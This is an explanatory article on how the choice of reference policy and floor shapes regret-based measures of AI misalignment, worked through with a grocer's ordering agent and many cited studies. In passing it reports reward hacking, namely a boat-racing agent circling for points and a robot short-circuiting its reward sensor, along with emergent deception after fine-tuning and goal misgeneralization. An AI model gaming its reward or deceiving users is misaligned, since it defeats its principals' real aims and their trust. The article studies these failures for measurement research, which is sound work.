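# Choosing the reference policy and baseline for regret-based measures of AI misalignment

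## What is regret, and why does it need something to compare with?

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the value that another available course of action would have brought and the value that the chosen one did bring. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage used regret in a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose an investor keeps everything in a money market fund and earns 1, while falling interest rates push the return on stocks to 12. The investor's regret is 11, even though the investor has lost no money.

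Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, use the same subtraction to measure how badly a system serves someone. They have to choose what to subtract from, because the same system can do much worse than the best conceivable alternative and clearly better than no system.

### Principal, agent and value

In economics, a principal is a person or group who hands a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager or voters to a representative. LaCroix (2026) applies these terms to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The AI system is the agent, and the principal may be its user, its designer, the company behind it or a person it affects. On this account, alignment is always relative to some principal and always a matter of degree. A system can serve one principal well and another badly,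 so its regret must be reported relative to a specific principal.

A grocer might let an AI agent decide what to order each week. The environment is everything the agent acts on and responds to, which here means the shelves, suppliers and customers. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a framework for measuring how far apart two scoring rules are, lets the policy depend only on the current state, while *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lets it depend on the whole history so far. The idea of regret is the same in either case.

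The reward is a number that scores each step by the principal's preferences. The grocer's reward might go up with fresh food sold and down with food thrown away and with regulars who leave empty-handed. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. One run of the shop then has the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first week's reward, r₁ the second week's, and so on. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can produce many different runs. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all of them, each weighted by its probability. If the agent's ordering earns 6 points every week and γ is 0.9, its value is 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + …, which comes to 60.

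Regret is then a subtraction:

Regret = J(reference policy) − J(agent's policy)

The reference policy is the policy the researcher compares the agent with. Regret is positive if the principal would have done better with the reference policy, and negative if the principal did better with the agent.

Both values in the subtraction use the principal's true reward, although developers seldom train an agent on it. They train the agent on a proxy reward that only approximates what the principal wants, such as the takings at the grocer's till. *STARC* defines regret using a true reward R₁, a proxy R₂ and two policies, where π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ under R₂. The regret of using π₂ instead of π₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), where J₁(π) is the value of policy π under R₁. The proxy affects which policy the agent learns, but not how regret scores that policy. If regret were computed from the takings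 instead, it would look lowest where the agent had learned to raise them at the grocer's expense.

The true reward is an idealization. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could write down their own preferences given enough time, and they treat the designer's uncertainty before then as another variable to average over. In a benchmark, the researcher stipulates the reward. For a real grocer, somebody has to estimate it, and any error in the estimate carries over into the calculated regret.

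### Why a value of 60 means nothing alone

We can't tell whether 60 is good from the number alone, because measures of preference of this kind have no fixed zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok therefore sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, as does any other set made by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, so no option has an absolute utility.

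The same is true of the grocer's points. If the grocer awards one extra point every week regardless of what happens, the agent's value rises from 60 to 70 without any change in what happens to the lettuces. If the grocer counts in tenths of a point, 60 becomes 600.

Subtracting one policy's value from another's removes the effect of the extra weekly point, which raises every policy's value by the same 10. It does not remove the effect of counting in tenths, which turns a regret of 40 into 400. Removing that effect requires dividing by another difference on the same scale. In the holiday example, the gap between Cardiff and Bangkok is 0.25 on one scale and 1 on the other, but on both scales it is a quarter of the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

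An absolute scale would require what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* describes as a privileged zero-utility option, and an argument that rational preferences should include one. Choosing a reference policy amounts to stipulating such an option.

When an agent has more than one principal, their regrets also cannot be compared without further assumptions. Two people can rank the three holidays identically, and even agree about the lottery, while one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. So a regret of 10 for the grocer and 20 for a customer does not show that the customer lost more.

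### The reference policy and the floor

Two choices stand behind a regret score. The reference policy fixes the zero, since an agent that matches it has no regret. The floor, which is the low end of the scale, fixes the unit:

Normalized regret = (J(reference) − J(agent)) / (J(reference) − J(floor))

An agent at the reference scores 0, an agent at the floor scores 1, and an agent worse than the floor scores above 1. A researcher who reports plain regret skips the division and keeps whatever units the reward has.

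Four candidates for the reference recur in the literature. The global optimum is the highest value that any policy could achieve for the principal. Most definitions of regret in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, use it or a close variant. The capability ceiling is the highest value that this particular agent could achieve by using its abilities fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures language models against an estimate of this ceiling. The third candidate is the human or existing policy that would otherwise do the job, a natural comparison for a principal deciding whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes that decision. The no-agent value is what results if nobody deploys the agent, and Marklund and colleagues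 treat it as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. The last two are baselines, meaning ordinary alternatives rather than optima.

Invented figures for the grocer show how much these can differ. Suppose an experienced buyer could do the ordering instead, and that without either of them, the wholesaler would keep filling a standing order.

| Reference | Value of the reference | Regret of an agent worth 60 |
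|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | 100 | 40 |
| Capability ceiling | 75 | 15 |
| Experienced buyer | 70 | 10 |
| No agent (standing order) | 40 | −20 |

Simple arithmetic connects the rows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on aligning language models at the moment of use, expresses regret against the optimum as the gap between the optimum and an anchor policy, minus the agent's gain over the anchor. With the standing order as anchor, that is 60 − 20 = 40. Once the researcher has picked the anchor, changing the agent can't affect the 60.

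Two choices of floor are common. Everitt and colleagues use random play, meaning the value of a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random. Skalse and colleagues use the lowest value any policy could produce, so they normalize by the distance from the best policy to the worst. If random ordering is worth 10 to the grocer and the worst possible ordering is worth −100, the same agent's regret of 40 against the same reference, the global optimum, becomes 40/90, or about 0.44, with the random floor and 40/200, or 0.20, with the worst-policy floor.

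A researcher can also choose a floor to suit the question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents RegretBench, a benchmark for how well language models judge when to ask a user for clarification. Its reference is a planner that works with the same possible user intentions, moves and penalties as the model under test. Its floor is answering immediately. A model near 0 behaves much like the planner, a model near 1 does about as well as answering immediately, and a model above 1 does worse than that by the benchmark's scoring. This floor makes sense because the benchmark is about the value of clarification. According to the paper, its regret is relative to that planner, so a score of 0 would not mean the conversation was the best possible.

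### Lost value and motives

Regret measures how much value the principal lost, but not why. The grocer's agent may fall 40 short of the optimum because it pursues takings, can't forecast demand well enough, doesn't put in the effort, or lacks information. LaCroix points out that an agent whose incentives match the principal's exactly can still act against the principal's wishes when the two know different things.

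In one of their block-stacking tests, Everitt and colleagues asked models to divide a set of blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to making full use of the abilities they had shown on the separate parts of the task, so their regret came mostly from low ability rather than low effort.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching an agent for longer does not by itself reveal its motives. They study people, but the mathematics covers any policy. They split behavior into a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they choose a planner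 that outputs that policy whatever the reward is. Preferring simple explanations does not help much, because someone who competently pursues a goal acts identically to someone who has the opposite goal but works against it just as competently, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet while holding a very strong hand. She may want to win the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She would make the same call in either case. They add that reading the procedure in Alice's head might show which outcome she wants, provided its parts mean what they appear to mean.

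In the same paper, Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to define when an AI agent overrides a person's preferences, for example through manipulative advertising or coercive brain surgery, and there the choice of zero causes trouble. They propose that an action overrides someone's preferences when it puts that person in a situation where the person's own behavior has high regret, measured by the person's own reward. In their model, the agent can leave a human alone or make the human pursue some other reward. If the human was already choosing perfectly, the definition agrees with common sense, because leaving them alone has zero regret and interfering has regret equal to the reward they then give up.

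People do not choose perfectly, though. The formula compares the agent's action with the best one available, and the agent could turn the human into a perfect maximizer of the human's own reward. Leaving an imperfect human alone falls short of that, so it can also count as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, writing that there is "no natural zero or default". They also concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

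Suppose the grocer always orders too much of a cousin's cheese. Under this definition, an agent that lets the habit continue may be overriding the grocer's preferences, while an agent that rewires the grocer to remove the habit is not. If we instead compare against leaving the grocer alone, the agent that does nothing has zero regret by construction. The agent that rewires the grocer now has negative regret, because the grocer's reward, as written, gives no weight to autonomy.

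## When does a different reference policy change which agent looks worse?

In the cheese example, switching the reference policy cleared the agent that left the grocer's habit alone, but it did not change which agent looked worse. The agent that changed the habit had lower regret under both reference policies.

The same is true of any two agents that do one task and share one reference. Subtract agent A's regret from agent B's, and the reference cancels:

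(J(reference) − J(B)) − (J(reference) − J(A)) = J(A) − J(B)

A more demanding reference raises every agent's regret by the same amount, and an easier one lowers every agent's regret equally. A change of reference can reorder the agents only if it changes their regrets by different amounts.

### One task and one shared reference

In another shop, the best possible ordering is worth 100, a human buyer 50, inaction 20, random ordering 10 and the worst possible ordering −100. Three agents compete for the job. Strong earns 60 but would earn 90 if it used its abilities fully. Weak earns 40, the most it can. Harmful earns 0, although it too could earn 90.

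| Reference | Regret of Strong | Regret of Weak | Regret of Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimum (100) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Human buyer (50) | −10 | 10 | 50 |
| Inaction (20) | −40 | −20 | 20 |
| Each agent's own ceiling (90, 40, 90) | 30 | 0 | 90 |

Strong has 20 points less regret than Weak, and Weak has 40 less than Harmful, whether the reference policy is the optimum, the human or inaction. The choice of reference changes only whether each agent does better or worse than the reference. All three agents fall short of the optimum, only Strong beats the human buyer, and only Harmful leaves the shop worse off than inaction would. Marklund and colleagues object to the optimum as a standard because it groups Weak with Harmful.

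Doing worse than a reference policy does not prove harm either, because the reference may be a good one. Marklund and colleagues make this point about a definition of reward hacking (scoring well on a proxy while doing badly on the true reward) that lets the researcher pick any reference policy. Weak, for example, is 10 points worse than the human buyer but 20 points better than inaction.

Percentage changes in regret depend on the reference more than rankings do. If a developer raises Weak's value from 40 to 45, its regret against the optimum falls by about 8 percent, from 60 to 55, but its regret against the human falls by half, from 10 to 5. A claim that a method "halves regret" therefore means little unless we know the reference.

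A shared floor cannot reorder the agents either, because it divides every regret by the same positive number.

### A reference that differs between agents

Weak moves from second place to first, with zero regret, when each agent is measured against its own ceiling. Its ceiling is 50 points lower than Strong's, but its value is only 20 points lower, so it has less regret than Strong. A principal who hired Weak for its perfect score would get 20 points less value than from Strong. Strong and Harmful have the same ceiling, so measuring each against its own ceiling can't change their order. In general, an agent with lower value overtakes another when its ceiling is lower by more than its value is. Everitt and colleagues found differences of this kind between the two rankings when they tested real language models.

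A benchmark can use an agent-specific reference even if it isn't described as a measure of regret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow data makes it misbehave more broadly. The benchmark's score is the rate of a bad behavior after fine-tuning minus the rate in the base model, divided by the largest possible increase from the base rate. The smallest divisor recorded is 0.297, for deception in Gemma-4-31B, because the base model already counted as deceptive in about 70 percent of cases.

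Suppose fine-tuning raised that model's deception rate from 70 to 80 percent and another model's from 10 to 30 percent. The first model now deceives far more often, but the second shows the larger rise, 20 points against 10. If we divide each rise by the largest rise that was possible, the first looks worse again, at about 0.33 against 0.22. All three measures are legitimate, but only the final rate measures how often the model will deceive a user.

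### Several environments

Most agents have to work in more than one environment. Suppose a grocer has agents A and B order stock in an ordinary month and again during a delivery strike. A earns 90 in the ordinary month and 10 in the strike, while B earns 60 and 30. The best possible orders would earn 100 and 40, and a human buyer would earn 60 and 40.

| Reference (ordinary month, strike) | Regrets of A | Regrets of B | Average regret, A and B | Worst regret, A and B |
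|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimum (100, 40) | 10, 30 | 40, 10 | 20 and 25 | 30 and 40 |
| Human buyer (60, 40) | −30, 30 | 0, 10 | 0 and 5 | 30 and 10 |

If the two months count equally, A's average regret is 5 points lower than B's under either reference, because the reference's average value cancels when we compare the agents, just as it did with one environment. More generally, A has the lower average regret whenever the ordinary month's probability is above 0.4, and this cutoff is the same for both references.

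Anderson and Zachary (2022) state the general version in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. When planners choose among investments such as power lines, the option with the lowest average regret is also the one with the lowest average cost. Marklund and colleagues also compare averages, so their choice of reference affects how bad an agent looks but not which agent looks worse.

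The choice of reference changes which agent has the higher worst regret. Against the optimum, A's worst regret is 30 and B's is 40. Against the human, A's is still 30, but B's falls to 10. B's worst month against the optimum is the ordinary one, where it misses 40 points that perfect ordering would have earned. The human misses the same 40 points, so B has no regret against the human in that month, and its worst month becomes the strike. Changing the reference can reverse the ranking in this way only if the gap between the two references varies across environments. Here the optimum is 40 points above the human in the ordinary month and level with the human in the strike.

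There are reasonable arguments for and against using the optimum in a worst-case rule. A wins under that rule even though it earns only 10 in the strike, while B earns 30. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) warns that minimizing worst-case regret can protect less against the worst scenario than planning for the forecast, because the rule may prioritize gains in the best scenarios.

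Anderson and Zachary, by contrast, argue for minimizing the worst regret. If a disaster would make every option costly, minimizing the worst cost means choosing by tiny differences between the options in that disaster, while regret gives weight to the scenarios where the choice matters. They simulated choices among three options under two equally likely scenarios, with random costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst regret led to an average cost of 0.3286, compared with 0.3429 for minimizing the worst cost. The advantage is small, and a planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely could do better by minimizing average cost directly.

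The researcher has to score any reference policy in the same environment as the agent. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives an example in which an existing policy earns either 10 or −10, depending on an unknown feature of the environment, and a new policy earns 11 or −9. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases, but a safety check that compares its worst result (−9) with the existing policy's best (10) rejects it.

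A reference designed for only one environment can also mislead. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025), a control engineering paper, compares controllers with an ideal one that knows future disturbances. If engineers design the ideal controller for the machine they expect and the real machine differs, the regret may understate the loss in performance. The paper therefore recomputes the ideal controller for each version of the machine.

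### Worst-case rules favor the reference

Either A or B can also serve as the reference. Whichever one does has no regret and looks better, since B's worst regret against A is 30 and A's worst regret against B is 20. When agents are ranked by worst-case regret, the reference agent ranks below another agent only if that agent does better in every environment. A company whose product is chosen as the baseline therefore has an advantage before testing starts.

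Medical decisions have the same structure. Suppose a trial leaves doctors unsure whether a drug delays recovery by up to 3 days or speeds it up by up to 5. If the status quo is no treatment, treating could delay recovery by 3 days, so a doctor following the worst-case rule withholds the drug. If the status quo is treatment, stopping could delay recovery by 5 days, so the doctor keeps giving it. If regret is measured against the best choice in each case, treating risks 3 days of regret and withholding risks 5, so the doctor treats.

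*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) shows how the choice of baseline changes the treatment rule when a trial's volunteers may differ from the patients who later get the treatment. Each rule treats a patient when the benefit that the trial measured for similar people reaches some threshold. The threshold is highest when the baseline is no treatment and lowest when the baseline is treatment. Minimizing worst-case regret against the optimum puts it exactly halfway between the two. If hidden differences between volunteers and patients have no effect, every rule treats anyone whose measured benefit is at least zero.

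*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a similar result for data in which hidden factors may have influenced who got treated. The rule with the best worst-case gain over a baseline keeps the baseline's decision whenever the range of plausible treatment effects includes zero. This caution makes sense if the baseline has a good record, but it preserves an arbitrary choice if somebody picked the baseline for convenience.

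The unknown can also be the principal's reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose designer wrote a reward for grass and dirt but forgot that the robot might meet lava. The robot keeps a set of candidate rewards that would explain the designer's choice, and plans for the worst of them. Adding the same constant to every action's features doesn't change the best plan if the robot maximizes expected reward. It can change the plan under worst-case planning, because each candidate reward gives that constant a different value. If the constant sets one action's features to zero, the robot takes that action unless every candidate prefers the alternative.

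Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point", and they tried three: the starting state, the average features of good behavior in training, and a measure of the total reward available in the environment. With the starting state as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidate reward functions disagree strongly. Results differed substantially across the three, and the training average worked best. They attribute this to the test maps resembling the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

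In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), changing the reference reverses a robot's route. The robot has to cross a grid of white and red cells to reach an exit, without knowing the penalty for either color. It sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells and never covers the top right of the grid. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration and looked for the policy with the best average performance over the worst 5 percent of them.

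When Brown and colleagues scored policies by their own return, the best one took a shortcut through a red cell, but when they first subtracted the demonstrator's return, the best one avoided red completely. Some candidate rewards penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, which favors a short route. The demonstrator also incurs penalties for white cells, so subtracting its return offsets much of that effect. The candidates that penalize red heavily then become the worst cases. When Brown and colleagues maximized the plain average instead, the demonstrator's return no longer affected the choice, and the policy took a shortcut through red.

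### Adding a losing agent can change the winner

Researchers often don't know the true optimum, so they use the best result among the agents they tested. Suppose a grocer does this with two agents. D earns 80 in an ordinary month and 20 in a strike, while E earns 60 and 30. The best results are 80 in the ordinary month and 30 in the strike, so D's worst regret is 10 and E's is 20, which makes E look worse.

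A third agent, F, joins the test and earns 10 and 50. The best results become 80 and 50. D's worst regret rises to 30, E's stays at 20, and F's is 70. E now ranks first, although D's and E's results haven't changed and F ranks last.

In economists' terms, such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls this failure of worst-case regret well known. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example with a player who is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Ranking the actions by worst-case expected value never produces this effect, because it scores each action without reference to the others.

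The problem is easy to exploit. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the cheapest in even one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the winner. The extra option has to be extremely cheap in that scenario, to raise the rivals' regret, and expensive in all the others, so that it does not win itself. They point out that Britain's National Grid uses a worst-regret analysis to decide which network projects to start, and that firms could game such a process.

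They also show that few rules avoid this problem. Suppose a rule ranks three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls as a regret rises. If a third option can never change the order of two others, the rule must amount to minimizing average cost under some set of probabilities. Comparing with the median option is harder to game, because one extreme entry barely moves the median. For AI agents, the simplest remedy is to fix the reference before testing starts. If the reference is the true optimum over all policies, or a human whose results are already recorded, adding F cannot change it.

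### Weights across tasks

Averaging regret across tasks guarantees the same ranking under a different reference policy only if each task keeps the same weight. Raw regret depends on the units of each task's reward, so researchers divide it by a range for that task. A different reference or floor can widen this range more on one task than on another, which changes the tasks' relative weights and may reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

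Atari games show how uneven the weights can get. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a test platform built on these games, discusses dividing each agent's score by a random player's. The random player scores close to 0 in Freeway, so learning agents' scores of 10 to 20 turn into thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent's ratio is above 1. An average over the two games would depend almost entirely on Freeway.

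Changing the reference policy can change how much each game counts without changing which agent ranks first. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) compares its agent, DreamerV2, with agents that learn without a model of the game, using both a professional gamer's scores and human world records to normalize the results. DreamerV2 came first on all four summary measures, though by different margins.

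One of those measures, which the paper recommends, caps each score at the world record so that a few extreme games can't dominate the average. With a cap, though, even a ranking by average regret can depend on the reference policy, as agents A and B from the strike example show. If the grocer ignores any performance above the human's, A's regrets of −30 and 30 become 0 and 30, which average 15, while B's average stays at 5, so B looks better. Against the optimum, which neither agent exceeds, the cap changes nothing, and A looks better with an average regret of 20 to B's 25.

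### A test for any regret score

A reader can check whether the ranking depends on the reference policy by asking three questions. If the answer to all three is no, the agents' raw values give the same ranking, and the reference policy affects only the verdict.

- **Does the reference vary by agent?** An agent can then score well because its standard is low, so look at its value too.
- **Does the reference vary by environment?** This is harmless in a plain average. If the score uses the worst case or caps good results, recompute it with another plausible reference.
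- **Does the reference change how much each task counts?** Compare the agents task by task before trusting the average.

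## What does comparison with the principal's best possible policy show?

Theoretical work on regret usually takes the global optimum as its reference, partly for convenience. The environment and the true reward determine the optimum, while a human or existing policy has to be specified separately. Another reason is that regret against the optimum is never negative, so an upper limit on it, called a regret bound, is a strong guarantee. If a researcher proves that an agent's regret is at most 5, no other policy would have earned the principal more than 5 extra points.

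*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) defines alignment by this kind of guarantee. A robot's policy is ε-value aligned if its value is within ε of the optimum from every starting state. The tester chooses the tolerance ε, and exact alignment means ε = 0. The paper studies short tests that separate aligned robots from misaligned ones within set error tolerances, for example by querying a robot's rewards, preferences or the actions it would take.

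Because the limit applies in every state, this definition is stricter than one that requires only a low average shortfall. Suppose the grocer's agent falls 2 points short of the optimum when it starts in an ordinary week and 50 points short when it starts with a broken freezer. With a tolerance of 10 points, it fails, even if the freezer breaks only once in twenty years. An agent that wants what the grocer wants but forecasts demand badly can fail too. If the tester can assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it pursues its own reward as well as possible, bad planning can't explain a failure. The paper shows that this assumption also makes efficient, provable tests possible.

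### What the best policy knows

"The best possible policy" is ambiguous when the agent is unsure what the principal wants. Suppose the grocer tells the agent to fill the front window for the holidays but doesn't say with what. The grocer is equally likely to want gingerbread or cheese. A window full of what the grocer wants is worth 100, a window full of the other is worth 0, and a mixed window is worth 60 either way. The agent could also ask first, but interrupting the grocer reduces the value by 5.

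| Reference | Value | Regret of a mixed window | Regret of asking first | Regret of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that knows what the grocer wants | 100 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Best policy that doesn't know but may ask | 95 | 35 | 0 | 45 |
| Best policy that doesn't know and may not ask | 60 | 0 | −35 | 10 |

The top row uses an all-knowing optimum as its reference. The other two use informed optima, meaning the best an agent could do given what it can find out. Marklund and colleagues define best-case value with an all-knowing optimum. It is the value of the best policy that could be chosen by someone who knew the principal's reward, the starting state and how the environment works, but not how chance events would turn out.

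An all-knowing optimum is always at least as high as an informed one. Take any single policy. In each case (gingerbread or cheese), the best policy for that case does at least as well as the one we picked, so it also does at least as well on average. This holds whichever policy we picked, including the best one:

E[max J(π)] ≥ max E[J(π)]

Here E is the average over what the principal might want. The policy on the left can change from case to case, while the one on the right must be the same in every case. Decision theorists call the difference between the two sides the expected value of perfect information. In the window example, it is 40 if the agent can't ask and 5 if it can.

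*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that the gap disappears if the agent can observe which case it is in, because a single policy can then contain the best plan for each case. If it can't, even the best available policy may have some regret, which the paper calls irreducible. An agent that asks the grocer first has a regret of 5 against the all-knowing optimum, all of it irreducible.

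An agent can have high regret against the all-knowing optimum without having made a mistake. In a single window, rather than on average, a lucky guess has no regret while the mixed window has 40, so an agent can score better through luck. Regret against an informed optimum depends on what the researcher lets the reference do. If the reference can't ask questions, an agent that makes a mixed window without asking gets a perfect score, even though a five-point question would have gained the grocer 35 points. A researcher who uses an informed optimum should therefore state which questions it may ask and which observations it may use.

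### When the agent can't trust its reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. It compares the true reward an agent collects with what an optimal policy would collect if it knew the environment, and takes the worst case over all the environments the agent might be in. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game went around in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score and losing every race. In another, an imagined house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum.

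They first prove that if nothing limits how rewards can be corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, has true reward 1 − r in the mirror image, and the corruption also changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two environments add up to 100.

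Suppose that over those 100 steps the best policy would earn 90 in the original environment and the worst would earn 10. In the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best and also earns 90. An agent that earns 70 in the original environment earns 30 in the mirror image, so its regrets are 20 and 60. If it earned more in one, it would earn equally less in the other, so its two regrets always add up to 80 and the larger is at least 40. For the robot, the shower reward might be fake and the reward for baking cakes real, or the other way around.

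High worst-case regret in this setting isn't evidence of bad design, since the agent lacks the information to do better. Limiting the corruption doesn't always lower the regret. Everitt and colleagues consider environments with few corrupt states, many rewarding ones and no way for the agent to get stuck. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some sets of such environments, both agents come close to the worst possible regret. With 100 states open to corruption, both have a regret of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The second agent does no better here because it can't learn which states are corrupt.

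Being able to check one state's reward from another does help. For example, a human supervisor in the lab could tell the robot what showering is really worth. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. If the agent can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, it can work out the true reward, by majority vote if necessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that under either condition, the agent that treats reward as evidence has an average regret per step that falls to zero over time.

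These results are a good reason to use regret bounds as a benchmark for learning agents. A bound covers every environment in a stated set, so an agent can't meet it by doing well on one convenient test. Designers can also compare bounds to see what kind of information is worth obtaining. In the shower example, an assessment of the shower made from outside it helps much more than a cleverer way of processing the same reward signal.

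Without such checks, an agent can limit its regret by choosing at random among all states with high observed reward, rather than going to the one with the highest. Everitt and colleagues show that this keeps regret per step to at most about 0.06 if no more than 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. This result relies on strong assumptions, including that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, an assumption that rarely holds outside toy problems.

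They also tested the idea on a small grid with four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. The best randomizing agent averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in true reward. Their observed rewards are nearly the same, but an optimal policy would earn a true reward of about 0.9 per step, so Q-learning's regret is about 0.89 and the randomizing agent's is about 0.14. Randomizing helped less with only one goal tile, where the best randomizing agent averaged 0.378 in true reward.

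### Traps

Researchers say that average regret vanishes when it approaches zero over time, and they often treat this as a sign that learning has succeeded. An agent can meet this standard despite large early losses. If the grocer's agent loses 1,000 points in its first year and orders perfectly from then on, its average weekly regret still vanishes.

That standard makes sense only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A trap is a situation that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it permanently loses value it could otherwise have had. Suppose the agent must sign a lifetime contract with one of two suppliers. One would deliver stock worth 1 point a week and the other would deliver nothing, and the agent cannot tell them apart beforehand. An all-knowing agent would sign with the good supplier and earn 1 point a week. If the agent signs with supplier A with probability p and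 with supplier B otherwise, its average weekly regret is 1 − p if A is the good one and p if B is. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, however long the agent runs the shop. Refusing to sign is worse, because the regret is then 1 whichever supplier is good.

So no learner can guarantee vanishing regret against an all-knowing optimum in environments with traps it can't recognize in advance, like this one. But the agent does as well as any policy without advance knowledge of the trap. Such a policy can expect at most half a point a week, and signing with either supplier achieves that.

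Theorists usually prove regret bounds by assuming that the environment has no traps. Everitt and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. This is reasonable for a video game that restarts, but not for a shop that can go bankrupt or a patient who can die. An agent that learns by trying everything may have an excellent regret bound in environments without traps and still be dangerous in environments with them, where the bound doesn't apply.

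Another option is to let the agent delegate any step to a human who may know about the traps. Marklund and colleagues report that Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes comparing such an agent with one that always delegates.

### Training an agent to minimize its worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the optimum to train agents, not only to score them. They want to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

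Standard training maximizes average value over randomly drawn mazes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it could produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be nearly optimal in training if the share of mazes where the two goals conflict is no larger than the training error. The policy can then do badly once those mazes become common.

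Their alternative is minimax regret training, in which an adversary looks for the mazes where the current policy has the most regret, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary supplies mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the optimum for any mixture of the available mazes. This is because a mouse that can see the whole maze could act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has at most ε of regret in any maze.

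Subtracting from the optimum is essential here because an adversary that looked only for the lowest value would pick mazes where walls block the way to the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in those mazes, so the mouse learns nothing. Regret is also 0, because the optimum is 0, so an adversary that seeks regret avoids them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried adversaries that minimize value, the adversaries quickly filled the training set with mazes where the mouse earned nothing. The resulting agents failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

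For their main experiments, they built three kinds of environment on a 13-by-13 grid:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner can replace going to the cheese.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, which makes keys worth collecting. The telling mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to want keys wastes time on them.

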